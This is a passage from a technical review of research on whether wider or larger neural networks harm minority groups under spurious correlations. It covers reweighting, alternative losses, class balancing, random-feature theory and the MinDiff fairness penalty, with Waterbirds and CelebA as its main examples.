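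A third result fits the max-margin account less well. In a ResNet with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, the importance weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs. The effect vanished only when Byrd and Lipton removed the normalization, and they could not explain why. The CelebA networks in the 2020 paper also used batch normalization and were trained for far less time, so the max-margin account may not fully explain their errors. It fits the Waterbirds model better, because that model is a logistic regression run to convergence. Its worst-group error under ordinary training was about 44%, less than two percentage points above the best that large models achieved with reweighting.

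Practitioners often stop training much sooner. Byrd and Lipton also tested BERT, a language model that users normally fine-tune for three or four epochs. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle.

### Losses whose weights do not fade

Wang and colleagues argue that weights lose their effect because of the shape of the loss, not the size of the model, so they replace the loss's exponential tail with a polynomial one. In its simplest form, the loss on an example with a large margin $m$ is $1/m$. A weight $\omega$ turns this into $\omega/m$, which is the loss of an unweighted example with a margin of $m/\omega$. With an exponential tail, the weight would subtract a constant from the margin. Here it divides the margin, so its effect lasts however large the margins become. They prove that a linear model trained this way on separable data converges to a direction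 that depends on the weights.

There is also a proof that the new loss can help when one class is rare. It assumes that the common class outnumbers the rare one by a factor of $\tau$, that there are many more features than examples, and that the test set is balanced. If $\tau$ is large enough, the max-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8. Under suitable conditions, the error with the new loss goes to zero as the data grow, provided that the rare class has a weight of about $\tau^3$ instead of the usual $\tau$. The proof does not cover spurious features.

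Their CelebA experiment does include the spurious feature. They trained ResNet-50s on 2% of the training set, which included only 33 blond men, until the networks fitted every photograph. Reweighting had little effect with the standard loss, but with the new loss it improved accuracy on a group-balanced test set, and squaring the weights improved it further. The gain over the reweighted standard loss reached 9 percentage points across their two datasets.

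Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, keep the exponential tail and change what goes into it. For an example in group $g$ with network output $f(x)$, their loss is

$$\ell = \omega_g \log\!\left(1 + e^{\iota_g}\, e^{-\Delta_g\, y f(x)}\right).$$

The loss has an ordinary weight $\omega_g$, an additive term $\iota_g$ and a multiplicative term $\Delta_g$ for each group $g$. For linear models on separable data, the first two provably make no difference in the limit, while $\Delta_g$ changes each group's margin, and a smaller $\Delta_g$ gives a larger margin. On Waterbirds, $\Delta_g$ was set so that waterbirds on land should have about 3.5 times the margin of landbirds on land.

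At the start of training, a small $\Delta_g$ reduces a group's influence, just as a small weight would. The additive term can compensate for this, so the loss includes both. The loss was tested on a ResNet-50 trained for 300 epochs on Waterbirds.

| Loss | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| Standard | 68.1% |
| Additive term only | 70.1% |
| Multiplicative term only | 75.4% |
| Both terms | 76.7% |
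| Group DRO | 75.2% |
| Both terms with group DRO | 78.9% |

The ranking matches the theorem's prediction, with most of the gain coming from the multiplicative term. It also fits the memorization argument. The penalty for memorizing a point grows with the square of its margin shortfall, so requiring a larger margin for minority points increases the penalty for relying on the spurious feature and memorizing those points.

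These results show that reweighting can work in an over-parameterized model. But even the best of these networks misclassified about a fifth of the examples in its worst group, and both methods require a group label for every training example.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) avoids that requirement with a method called memorization-aware training. The method first trains two networks, each on half of the training set, and uses each to predict the labels of the half it has not seen. A network cannot have memorized those examples, so its mistakes on them indicate where it relies on a feature that does not generalize. The method then calibrates the held-out probabilities and adds their logarithms to the outputs of a new network during training, which raises the loss on examples that the first networks got wrong.

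With group labels only in the validation set, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% under ordinary training to 90.5% on CelebA, and from 72.6% to 88.1% on Waterbirds, where two competing methods did slightly better. The correction is additive, so Kini and colleagues' theorem suggests that its effect would fade if training continued for very long. Bayat and colleagues stop training when worst-group accuracy on the validation set no longer improves, so they did not test this.

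Later methods also use memorization as a signal. *FairDropout* (2025) builds on a technique that locates memorization in particular neurons and applies it to spurious correlations. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) uses memorization scores to select training data.

### How far real networks meet the theorem's conditions

The theorem requires a majority share of at least 99.95% and at least 100 minority points, which means more than 200,000 training points. The majority share on Waterbirds is 95%, and the simulation shows harm at 90%, so the proof requires a more extreme imbalance than the effect does. The proof limits the share of majority points that the model memorizes to about 8.4 times the ratio of minority to majority points. This limit is 0.4% at a ratio of 1 to 2,000. At the Waterbirds ratio it would be 44%, which would not rule out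 reliance on the core feature, because in the theorem that requires memorizing only about 16%.

CelebA fits the theorem much less well than Waterbirds. The majority in the theorem is all the points whose attribute matches their label. On CelebA these are the blond women and the non-blond men, who make up only 55% of the training set, while the largest single group, non-blond women, counts as part of the minority. A network that relied on gender alone would still have to memorize 73,016 photographs, so the number of points to memorize doesn't explain why it would do so. More likely, the network uses hair color, and gender affects its prediction when the hair color is unclear.

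The theorem also assumes that the spurious feature is far less noisy than the core one. Sagawa and colleagues point out that this may not be true, and that a core feature could be accurate but too complex for training to favour. Bayat and colleagues study a related case, in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly but has smaller values than the spurious feature. A feature with larger values needs a smaller weight to reach the same margin, which adds less to the weight norm, and gradient descent learns that feature sooner.

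In their example, 90% of the points are in the majority and the spurious feature is five times as large as the core feature. Without noise features, the model first learns the spurious feature, then moves to the core feature to fit the remaining points, and finally classifies both groups correctly. With noise features, it memorizes the minority and never moves to the core feature. The simple count gives the opposite prediction, because using the core feature leaves nothing to memorize. Their theorem requires a majority of only 50.1%. But it also requires only that the number of noise features be much larger than the logarithm of the number of examples. This condition seems too weak, because a linear model cannot memorize nearly half of its examples with far fewer noise features than examples.

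It is less clear how much of this carries over from linear models to deep networks. *Position* (2026), an essay on machine-learning research, recounts that Lyu and Li extended the max-margin result in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. They also found that, in networks trained on small images, margins kept growing after training error reached zero. A ResNet does not fit this class exactly because it has shortcuts and batch normalization. A max-margin result for deep networks also does not establish that memorizing each example requires its own increase in the weight norm, as it does in linear models when noise vectors are perpendicular.

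The least realistic assumption may be the one about width. The theorem compares a model with no noise features to one with an enormous number of them, so it does not describe what happens in between or locate a turning point at the interpolation threshold. The proof requires $N$ to be at least on the order of $n^{12}$, which for 200,000 points is more than $10^{60}$. Every feature that extra width adds in this model is also pure noise, useful only for memorizing, whereas extra channels in a CelebA network can also help it detect hair.

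## The case that larger models do not hurt minority groups

The harm to small groups appeared in networks trained with reweighting, which requires group labels. Many developers lack these labels and rely on ordinary training. Several teams have found that larger networks trained this way make fewer mistakes on average than smaller ones and do about as well, sometimes better, on the group with the lowest accuracy. If so, a developer without group labels has no reason to choose a smaller network to protect minority groups.

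### The same sweeps without reweighting

The first evidence for this view comes from the 2020 paper that reported the harm. In an appendix, Sagawa and colleagues repeated their experiments with ordinary training, using the same kinds of model and range of widths.

| Data | Worst-group error at all widths | Lowest average error | Width of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Above 50% | 4.6% | 96 channels |
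| Waterbirds | About 44% | 4.2% | 6,000 features |
| Simulation | Above 48% | 9.0% | 9,000 features |

All three models with the lowest average error were over-parameterized. Without reweighting, the small networks had no advantage on the worst group. Every CelebA network in the sweep then had a worst-group error of over 50%, including the width-1 network, whose error was 25.6% with reweighting. A developer who cannot reweight would therefore gain little or nothing for blond men by choosing a small network, and would lose accuracy on everyone else.

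This is good evidence against using small networks as a remedy, but weaker evidence that width has no effect. "Above 50%" is only a lower bound, so a rise from 55% to 65% would also fit.

### Standard networks of different sizes

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested ordinary training on a much wider range of networks. They varied depth in ResNets (18 to 152 layers) and in VGG networks, an older design without shortcuts (11 to 19 layers). They varied width in ResNet-18 (a quarter of the standard width to full width) and in MobileNet, a compact design (a tenth to full width). They trained the ResNets from both ImageNet and random starting weights, but VGG and MobileNet only from ImageNet weights.

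Pham and colleagues used Waterbirds, the CelebA hair task and a second CelebA task, in which the network detects lipstick and earrings are the spurious feature. The worst group in that second task is people who wear earrings but no lipstick, with 4,516 training examples. They also trained BERT models of different sizes on MultiNLI. The image networks trained for 100 or 200 epochs, until they fitted all or nearly all of the training data, and the reported errors are averages over the last ten epochs. To estimate the uncertainty, Pham and colleagues reshuffled the examples between the training, validation and test sets and retrained the models.

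| Starting weights | Waterbirds | Both CelebA tasks | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Worst-group error falls with size | Little change | Worst-group error falls with size |
| Random | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Worst-group error did not clearly rise with size in any of these series. Pham and colleagues therefore advise developers without group labels to use larger pretrained models.

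Their headline figure is that a pretrained ResNet-152 has a worst-group error on Waterbirds "approximately 18.39%" lower than a pretrained ResNet-18. They do not say whether this is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points. If the ResNet-18 had an error of 50%, the ResNet-152 would have an error of about 41% in the first case and about 32% in the second. The larger model has the lower error either way, but quoting the figure as an 18-point improvement could overstate the difference.

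The improvement probably comes more from pretraining than from size itself. Deeper ResNets trained from random weights did no better than shallower ones at classifying waterbirds on land. A larger network probably learns more useful features from ImageNet that help it recognize a bird against an unusual background. This distinction may not matter much to developers, who usually start from pretrained weights.

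Most of these comparisons also leave out very small networks. A quarter-width ResNet-18 has 16 channels in its first block, already above the 11 channels where Veldanda and colleagues place the interpolation threshold for CelebA. The ResNet series therefore mostly compare over-parameterized networks with even larger ones. Pham and colleagues repeated the 2020 sweeps under ordinary training, starting from a ResNet-10 of width 1, and their runs do cross the threshold. Larger models showed no harm in these runs. Worst-group error on the CelebA hair task fell slightly with width and levelled off near 50%, and on Waterbirds it fell and then stayed around 50% beyond 1,000 random features.

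### Later measurements on more datasets

Later work mostly supports this finding. *the effects of scale on worst-group performance* (2022), a set of personal research notes, reports results for pretrained ResNets, with 11 training runs per size. Disparities between groups did not shrink consistently with size on CelebA, and shrank slightly on Waterbirds. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, found no clear relation between size and fairness across nine networks with 11.6 to 126.9 million parameters.

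The broadest comparison, in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026), used ordinary training on seven image datasets with ResNets of 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers. From the smallest to the largest network, performance in the worse-off group rose by between 0.8 and 4.3 points on four datasets and fell by less than half a point on the other three. On CelebA, where the task was detecting wavy hair, accuracy in the worse-off group was between 83.5% and 83.8% at every size. On Waterbirds, it rose from 84.2% to 88.5%.

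Unlike the groups used elsewhere, however, these are defined by attribute alone, so all birds on land form one group. Only 22% of the Waterbirds test images with land backgrounds show waterbirds, so a network could get 84.2% of the land images right and still misclassify 71% of the waterbirds among them. Tan and colleagues' equalized odds score is more informative because it compares error rates on the two backgrounds separately for each label, with 100 meaning no difference. On Waterbirds, the score rose from 66.5 to 80.6, so the larger networks do seem to rely less on the background. On CelebA, it showed no trend. Tan and colleagues conclude that a larger model is not a reliable way to make a classifier fairer, which is compatible with larger models doing no harm.

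Larger gains are possible when developers also balance the classes. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that, with suitable class balancing, larger pretrained models improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12% among models that fit their training data perfectly. Balancing requires knowing how many waterbirds and landbirds there are, but not which backgrounds they appear on.

### A theory in which width helps the minority

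Maity and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for these results. They study regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a label. Both groups have inputs $x$ from the same distribution, but different rules connect the inputs to the outcome:

$$y = \beta_0^\top x + \varepsilon \ \text{ (minority)}, \qquad y = \beta_1^\top x + \varepsilon \ \text{ (majority)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\tau^2$, and $p$ is the majority's share of the training data. Because the inputs look the same in both groups, the model cannot use them to distinguish the groups and has to apply one rule to everyone.

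The model is a random-feature model with $N$ features and $n$ training examples. Its size relative to the data is the ratio of features to samples, $\gamma = N/n$. In regression the interpolation threshold is at $\gamma = 1$. The minority risk $R_0$ is the average squared difference between the model's prediction $\hat f(x)$ and the minority's true rule. It splits into two parts:

$$R_0 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\left(\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon \hat f(x) - \beta_0^\top x\right)^2\right]}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_\varepsilon\, \hat f(x)\right]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

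Variance measures how much the predictions would change if the noise in the training outcomes were different. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the predictions over all such changes.

Maity and colleagues derive formulas for both parts when the number of features, examples and input dimensions all grow in proportion. Let $\delta = \beta_1 - \beta_0$ be the difference between the two rules and $\bar\beta = p\beta_1 + (1-p)\beta_0$ their average, weighted by group size. Past the threshold, the formulas simplify to

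$$\text{variance} = \tau^2\, V(\gamma), \qquad \text{bias} = \|\bar\beta\|^2 B(\gamma) + p(1-p)\|\delta\|^2\, V(\gamma) + c.$$

$B(\gamma)$ and $V(\gamma)$ are the bias and variance that the same model would have if there were only one group, with coefficients of length one and noise of variance one. Both peak at the threshold and then fall, as in ordinary double descent, because a wider model can fit the same points with smaller coefficients. The last term, $c$, does not depend on width, so the minority's bias and variance also fall past the threshold.

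The middle term of the bias, which may be the least expected, reflects disagreement between the groups. Because the model cannot distinguish the groups, their disagreement acts like extra noise in the outcomes. Wider models are less sensitive to noise, so the disagreement affects them less.

The constant $c$ reflects the cost of learning an average rule that mostly follows the majority. Suppose the majority is 80% of the data, the two rules are exact opposites with coefficients of length one, and there is no other noise. With ReLU features and twice as many training examples as input dimensions, the formulas give these risks:

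| Features per training example | Minority risk | Majority risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.14 | 1.29 | 1.85 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.65 | 1.85 |
| Unlimited | 2.42 | 0.57 | 1.85 |

Extra width lowers the risk by the same amount in both groups, so the difference between them does not change. A model that always predicted zero would have a risk of 1 in each group. Even the widest model does much worse than that for the minority, although it does better than a narrower over-parameterized model. Opposite rules are an extreme case, and the difference shrinks to zero as the two rules approach agreement.

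### Limits of the theory

Maity and colleagues first analysed plain linear regression, where the minority can do worse as the model grows. If the two groups share the same rule, the risk past the threshold approaches

$$\|\beta_0\|^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{\gamma}\right) + \frac{\tau^2}{\gamma - 1}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{d}{n},$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The first term grows with $\gamma$ because the only way to enlarge a linear model is to add inputs, and $n$ examples can reveal the coefficients in only $n$ directions. With a signal ten times as strong as the noise, the risk rises from 6 times the noise variance at $\gamma = 2$ to 8.25 times at $\gamma = 5$.

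That increase does not harm minorities in particular, since everyone in this example follows the same rule. Maity and colleagues found the linear result unsatisfactory, partly because it disagreed with the experiments of Pham and colleagues, so they moved to random features, which allow the model to grow while the inputs stay fixed. This is sensible, because widening an image network does not add pixels to the photographs. But the agreement between theory and experiment is weaker evidence than it would be if they had chosen the model without knowing the experimental results.

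Classification is a more serious limit, since Waterbirds and CelebA are both classification tasks. When Maity and colleagues simulated a random-feature classifier, extra width always reduced the majority's error, but it reduced the minority's error only when the angle between the two groups' coefficients was acute. Extra width increased the minority's error when the angle was obtuse. An obtuse angle means that evidence for a label in one group tends to be evidence against it in the other.

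They attribute the difference from regression partly to the difficulty of separating signal from noise in classification, and leave the theory open. Another likely reason is that a classifier's prediction depends only on which side of a line an example falls. Extra width makes the model follow the average rule more consistently, so it gets more of the minority wrong if that rule points away from the minority's own. In regression, the same model would still benefit from less erratic predictions.

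The theory also assumes that inputs have the same distribution in both groups. Maity and colleagues call this the worst case for the minority, because a large model cannot use differences in the inputs to treat the groups separately. But the assumption rules out a spurious feature like the background in Waterbirds, which differs between groups and is easier for the model to learn than the bird. The theory therefore leaves out the mechanism that Sagawa and colleagues blame for the harm.

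Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, analyze a regression model in which the groups' inputs differ, with some features varying only in the minority. The minority's risk can peak at more than one model size, depending on the ratio of input features to examples and on how many features the groups share. It levels off as the model grows, but sometimes at a higher value than the majority's. Enlarging a model from just below one of these peaks could therefore raise the minority's risk, and no amount of extra width is certain to close the gap between the groups.

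### When the minority's error stays high

Not increasing the worst group's error is a low standard when that error starts out so high. In both CelebA sweeps, wide networks with ordinary training still misclassify about half or more of the blond men. On both CelebA and Waterbirds, the models with the lowest average error in the 2020 sweeps had a worst-group error more than ten times that average.

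If a larger network makes fewer mistakes on blond women and the same number on blond men, its gap in false negative rates grows, so by the equal opportunity criterion it is less fair than the smaller one.

Some newer evidence suggests that larger models tend to help most on images that are already easier to classify. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) examines vision-language models on UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and a nearby object both tend to match the type of car. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 for images where both clues agreed with the label and 0.16 for images where both contradicted it. The second correlation is weak but still positive, so it does not suggest that larger models do worse on images where the clues are misleading.

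Pham and colleagues recommend group DRO, rather than a larger network, to anyone who has group labels. They compare their own ordinary training with the 2019 results for group DRO with strong regularization, which reached a worst-group accuracy of 84.6% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. They list accuracies of 39.5% and 58.4% for ordinary training, but these are probably error rates entered by mistake, since ordinary training in 2019 gave worst-group errors of 40.0% and 58.9% on the same datasets. Either way, ordinary training misclassified at least 39% of the worst group on both datasets, compared with less than 16% for group DRO.

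Maity and colleagues likewise warn against using over-parameterization to improve minority performance, and consider methods designed for that purpose far more effective. They conclude only that larger models trained in the ordinary way are unlikely to increase disparities, and in their classification results even this depends on how different the groups are.

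## What decides whether extra width helps or harms

The studies that disagree mostly ran different experiments. Sagawa and colleagues found that width harms small groups when networks are trained with reweighting. Pham and colleagues found no harm, but they used ordinary training, often on networks pretrained on ImageNet. *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, by LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, also considers the number of training examples per label, which Pham and colleagues did not vary. The table compares the experiments that measured performance on the worst group as models grew.

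| Study | Training objective | Pretraining | How size varied | Measure of harm | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Reweighting by group | None on CelebA, frozen ResNet-18 on Waterbirds | Channels on CelebA, random features on Waterbirds | Worst-group error | Worse on both |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Ordinary training | As above | As above | Worst-group error | Poor at every size |
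| Pham and colleagues | Ordinary training | With and without | Width and depth separately | Worst-group error | Better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI if pretrained, otherwise flat |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Ordinary training, labels unbalanced | All pretrained | Width and depth together | Worst-group accuracy | Flat or worse |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Suitable balancing of labels | All pretrained | Width and depth together | Worst-group accuracy | Mostly better |

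Veldanda and colleagues also varied width, but mainly to test a fairness penalty, which is a separate question.

### Reweighting

The 2020 experiments come close to a controlled test of reweighting, because Sagawa and colleagues trained the same range of widths with and without it. Reweighting greatly lowered worst-group error in the small models and hardly at all in the wide ones, so most of the rise with width reflects a benefit that the wide models lose. (LaBonte and colleagues describe the 2020 result as harm under ordinary training, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is.)

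Even with reweighting, the harm depends on the data. When Sagawa and colleagues made the spurious feature less noisy in their simulation, worst-group error rose in the wide models but barely changed in the small ones, which relied mainly on the core feature. A larger majority raised the error of both. With a small enough majority and a noisy enough spurious feature, the wide models did better on the worst group than the small ones under the same training objective.

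### Pretraining

Pretraining alone does not prevent the harm, since the Waterbirds models in the 2020 paper also used pretrained features. But those models all used the same frozen ResNet-18, while each larger network that Pham and colleagues fine-tuned started with its own, probably better, ImageNet features.

They repeated the frozen-feature experiment with ordinary training, which helps to separate the effect of the objective from that of better features. Worst-group error no longer rose with width, but it soon levelled off. Changing the objective was therefore enough to remove the harm, but not to produce the steady improvement they saw with larger pretrained networks.

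On CelebA, even the pretrained networks did not improve with size. One likely reason is that ImageNet's labels include many bird species but no hair colors.

### Class balance

A class is all the examples with one label, such as waterbirds on either background. In the training sets, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, and people without blond hair outnumber those with it by 5.7 to 1. A blond man is therefore at a disadvantage both because he belongs to the rarer class and because his gender is evidence that he isn't blond.

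LaBonte and colleagues compared three ways of balancing classes. Subsetting discards examples from the larger class, upsampling draws examples from the smaller class more often, and upweighting multiplies the smaller class's loss. They trained without early stopping, and on CelebA they trained for about three times as many steps as usual.

On CelebA, worst-group accuracy with upsampling or upweighting fell sharply during training and ended no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the network repeatedly trains on the same few blond men. The drop is also consistent with the theory that example weights lose their effect once a network can fit its training data.

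Subsetting avoided the collapse on CelebA. It keeps all 1,387 blond men and discards more than four-fifths of the photographs of people without blond hair, which raises the share of men who are blond from 2% to about 11%. Being male then predicts hair color less well.

On Waterbirds, subsetting made things worse. Cutting the landbirds down to the number of waterbirds leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, making that group as rare as waterbirds on land. Combining subsetting with upsampling worked better. LaBonte and colleagues discarded landbirds until they outnumbered waterbirds by only 2 to 1, then upsampled the waterbirds, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone. On CelebA, subsetting gave the best result, 74.1%.

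To test the effect of size, they fine-tuned six versions of ConvNeXt-V2, a newer convolutional network, with 3.4 to 87.7 million parameters. From the smallest to the largest, width rises from 40 to 128 channels in the first stage and depth from 12 to 36 blocks, so the comparison cannot isolate width. With suitable balancing, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA kept rising well past the interpolation threshold. Without balancing, or with the wrong balancing method, larger models did no better or did worse. The steepest declines were on CivilComments, a set of online comments that a language model has to label as toxic or not. These results count against Pham and colleagues' conclusion that size does no harm under ordinary training.

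LaBonte and colleagues also repeated the ResNet comparison of Pham and colleagues with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, balancing made the improvement with size much stronger, whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy at every size but left the trend flat. Larger ConvNeXt networks improved on CelebA, so class balance is not the only factor. The difference between the ResNet and ConvNeXt results could come from the networks' design or from what they learned in pretraining.

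### Why a wide model may rely on a spurious feature without reweighting

Several theories address ordinary training directly. Bombari and Mondelli study regression on inputs with a core part and a spurious part. To measure reliance on the spurious part, they replace the core part with one from an unrelated example, $\tilde{x}_{\text{core}}$, and compute how the model's output still varies with the original label:

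$$\mathcal{C} = \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde{x}_{\text{core}},\, x_{\text{spu}}),\; y\big).$$

If a truck replaces the boat in a picture but the blue background stays, any remaining tendency to predict "boat" must come from the background.

A plain linear regression with more examples than inputs has a $\mathcal{C}$ of zero on average. Adding a ridge penalty, which penalizes the squared size of the coefficients, can make this average nonzero, because splitting the weight between two correlated features gives smaller coefficients even if only one of the features determines the label.

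Suppose the core and spurious features are single numbers with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the label equals the core feature. With unlimited data, a penalty of 0.05 moves the core coefficient from 1 to 0.82 and the spurious one from 0 to 0.15. If the correlation were 0.5, the spurious coefficient would be 0.03.

Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very wide random-feature model makes almost the same predictions as a linear regression with a ridge penalty of

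$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{\mu_1^2} + \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\, p}\,\lambda.$$

Here $2d$ is the number of inputs, $n$ the number of examples, $p$ the number of random features and $\lambda$ any penalty the developer adds. The constants $\mu_1$ and $\tilde{\mu}$ measure the linear and non-linear parts of the function that produces the features. The first term remains when $\lambda$ is zero, so a wide model trained without a penalty relies on the spurious feature as if it had one.

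In their simulation with 2,000 examples and 800 inputs, a standard non-linear function gave an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the model clearly relied on the spurious feature. With a nearly linear function, the penalty was about 0.005 and the model hardly relied on that feature.

Width appears only in the second term, which is zero without an added penalty. A very wide model can therefore rely on a spurious feature that a plain linear regression would ignore, but making it even wider has almost no effect. This fits the flat curves under ordinary training, although the models in those experiments were narrower than the theorem requires. The theorem also does not cover model sizes around the interpolation threshold, where the two views differ most.

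A model may also rely on a shortcut instead of a core feature because the core feature is harder to learn. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, favors a shortcut in a setting based on XOR, a rule that depends on whether two inputs differ.

### Gaps that remain at any size

Subramonian and colleagues ask when training one model on two groups widens the gap between them. They compare a single model $\hat{f}$ for both groups with separate models $\hat{f}_1$ and $\hat{f}_2$, each trained on one group. If $R_s$ is the expected squared error in group $s$, their measure of bias amplification is

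$$\frac{\left|R_2(\hat{f}) - R_1(\hat{f})\right|}{\left|R_2(\hat{f}_2) - R_1(\hat{f}_1)\right|}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the shared model has a larger gap than the separate models. This can happen even when the groups are equal in size and there is no spurious correlation. If the data have more inputs than examples, the ratio is near 1 in very small models, peaks when the number of parameters equals the number of examples, and levels off above 1 in wide models. Wide models amplify the gap most when the number of inputs is close to the number of examples.

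When some features vary only in the minority group, that group's error can stay above the majority's even in the widest models. The gap shrinks as the groups share more of their features.

The random features in this theory are linear combinations of the inputs, so a model with at least as many features as inputs can express every linear rule. If there are also fewer inputs than examples and no penalty, adding more features doesn't change the least-squares rule it learns. Some inputs vary only in the minority group. Only that group's examples contain information about the coefficients of those inputs, so errors in those coefficients affect only the minority.

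Subramonian and colleagues call a model over-parameterized when it has more parameters than examples. But a linear model with fewer inputs than examples cannot fit noisy labels perfectly, however many random features it has, so the permanent gap in this case has nothing to do with memorization. With more inputs than examples, wide models can fit the data perfectly, and the results on amplification apply to them. They acknowledge that non-linear networks, which can learn new features, may behave differently.

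### A larger share of the data does not always help

In the 2020 simulation, wide models did better on the minority when it made up more of the data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?*, argue that the effect of a group's share depends on how much its inputs vary. They analyze a network with one hidden layer, trained on groups with normally distributed inputs. As a group's share grows, their upper bounds on the error fall if the group's inputs vary less than other groups' inputs, and rise if they vary more. They explain that very large inputs push the network's sigmoid functions to their limits, where the training signal is weak.

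Their synthetic tests are consistent with this. When the minority's inputs had ten times the variance of the majority's, raising the minority's share from zero to 30% increased its test loss. When the majority had the larger variance, raising the minority's share to 50% reduced the minority's test loss.

Li and colleagues also trained a small ResNet on 5,000 CelebA photographs and varied the proportions of men and women. Increasing the minority's share had opposite effects depending on whether men or women were the minority. They attribute this to the network's features varying more among men than among women, but the measured variation was 5.18 for men and 4.97 for women, a difference of about 4%, which seems small to explain opposite trends.

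LaBonte and colleagues found a related pattern in fine-tuned networks, where the minority group's features within each class almost always varied more along their main direction than the majority group's, even after class balancing. This difference may help explain why gaps between groups remain in balanced data, but neither study tested whether it changes the effect of model size. Li and colleagues' theory also keeps width constant and assumes far more examples than parameters, so it does not describe over-parameterized networks.

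### Where each view holds

There is direct evidence that extra width does harm when a network trains with group reweighting until it fits its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues tested the role of reweighting on both image datasets, but they varied the strength of the spurious feature only in simulation, so we can only infer that a weaker spurious feature would remove the harm on real photographs.

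Results from ordinary training on Waterbirds and CelebA directly support the view that width does no harm, but the declines on CivilComments show that this does not hold everywhere. Suitable class balancing can make pretrained networks improve with size when their performance would otherwise stay flat, but it did not do so for ResNets on CelebA. Better ImageNet features plausibly cause the improvement with size, but these experiments did not compare networks of the same size with better and worse pretraining. The claim that the permanent gaps in the regression theory also occur in deep networks is an inference too.

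The most useful missing experiment would be to apply group reweighting to pretrained networks of increasing size and train each until it fits the training data perfectly. Larger networks would have better features but benefit less from the reweighting, and existing results do not show which effect would be stronger.

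## The case that fairness penalties stop working in wide networks

Reweighting loses much of its effect once a network can fit its training data, and fairness penalties may have a similar problem. If a penalty depends on the difference in error rates between two groups, there is no difference left to reduce once the network gets every training example right. Veldanda and colleagues tested this with the MinDiff penalty and found that it narrowed the gap between blond women and blond men in small networks but had little effect in large ones. Their CelebA results support this finding less firmly than their summary suggests, and contradict one of their other claims.

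### How MinDiff works

MinDiff adds a penalty to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{MMD}(S_0, S_1).$$

On CelebA, $S_0$ is the set of scores the network gives to blond women, and $S_1$ is the set it gives to blond men. The developer chooses $\lambda$, the strength of the penalty. MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, measures how far apart two sets of numbers are.

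Penalizing the FNR gap directly would be difficult, because a small change to the parameters usually leaves every photograph on the same side of the decision threshold. The gap then stays the same and provides no useful gradient for training. Scores change smoothly with the parameters, so MinDiff compares those instead.

The discrepancy depends on how similar the scores are within each group and between the groups. If the two groups' scores are thoroughly mixed, a blond man's score is on average as close to a blond woman's as to another blond man's, and the discrepancy is zero. For $m$ women with scores $s_i$ and $n$ men with scores $t_j$, it is

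$$\mathrm{MMD} = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, s_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(s_i, t_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(t_i, t_j), \qquad k(s,t) = e^{-(s-t)^2/\ell^2}.$$

The function $k$ measures how similar two scores are. It equals 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by $\ell$. With $\ell = 0.1$, two scores that differ by 0.1 have a similarity of 0.37, and two that differ by 0.3 have almost none.

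Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, introduced this version of the penalty at Google. An earlier version penalized the correlation between score and group, which matched the averages and spreads of the two sets but not their full distributions. They compared the two on census records of more than 40,000 people, where the task was to predict who earned over $50,000. Without a penalty, the network was 84.5% accurate, and its false positive rates for men and women differed by 12 percentage points. The new penalty could bring this difference below one point while keeping accuracy above 83%. The correlation penalty never got it below two. (Prost and colleagues equalized false positives because a positive prediction in their setting is bad for the person. Swapping the labels turns this into the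 FNR gap.)

Their network had one hidden layer of 64 units, almost certainly too small to memorize the training set. The experiment therefore showed that the penalty works when training errors remain, but did not test what happens when they disappear.

Google also used MinDiff in several of its content moderation classifiers. In *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, Prost and Beutel (2020) explain that Google often couldn't use a different threshold for each group, because a product rarely knows which group a user belongs to. MinDiff needs that information only during training, and only for some examples.

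TensorFlow appears to have stopped maintaining *tensorflow-model-remediation*, the library that contains MinDiff. The Python package index piwheels lists no release after May 2022. TensorFlow last changed the library's public code repository (TensorFlow, 2020) in March 2023 and has since archived it. On its website, TensorFlow still recommends MinDiff for achieving equal opportunity and describes the loss as, in theory, independent of the model's architecture.

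### How the penalty disappears

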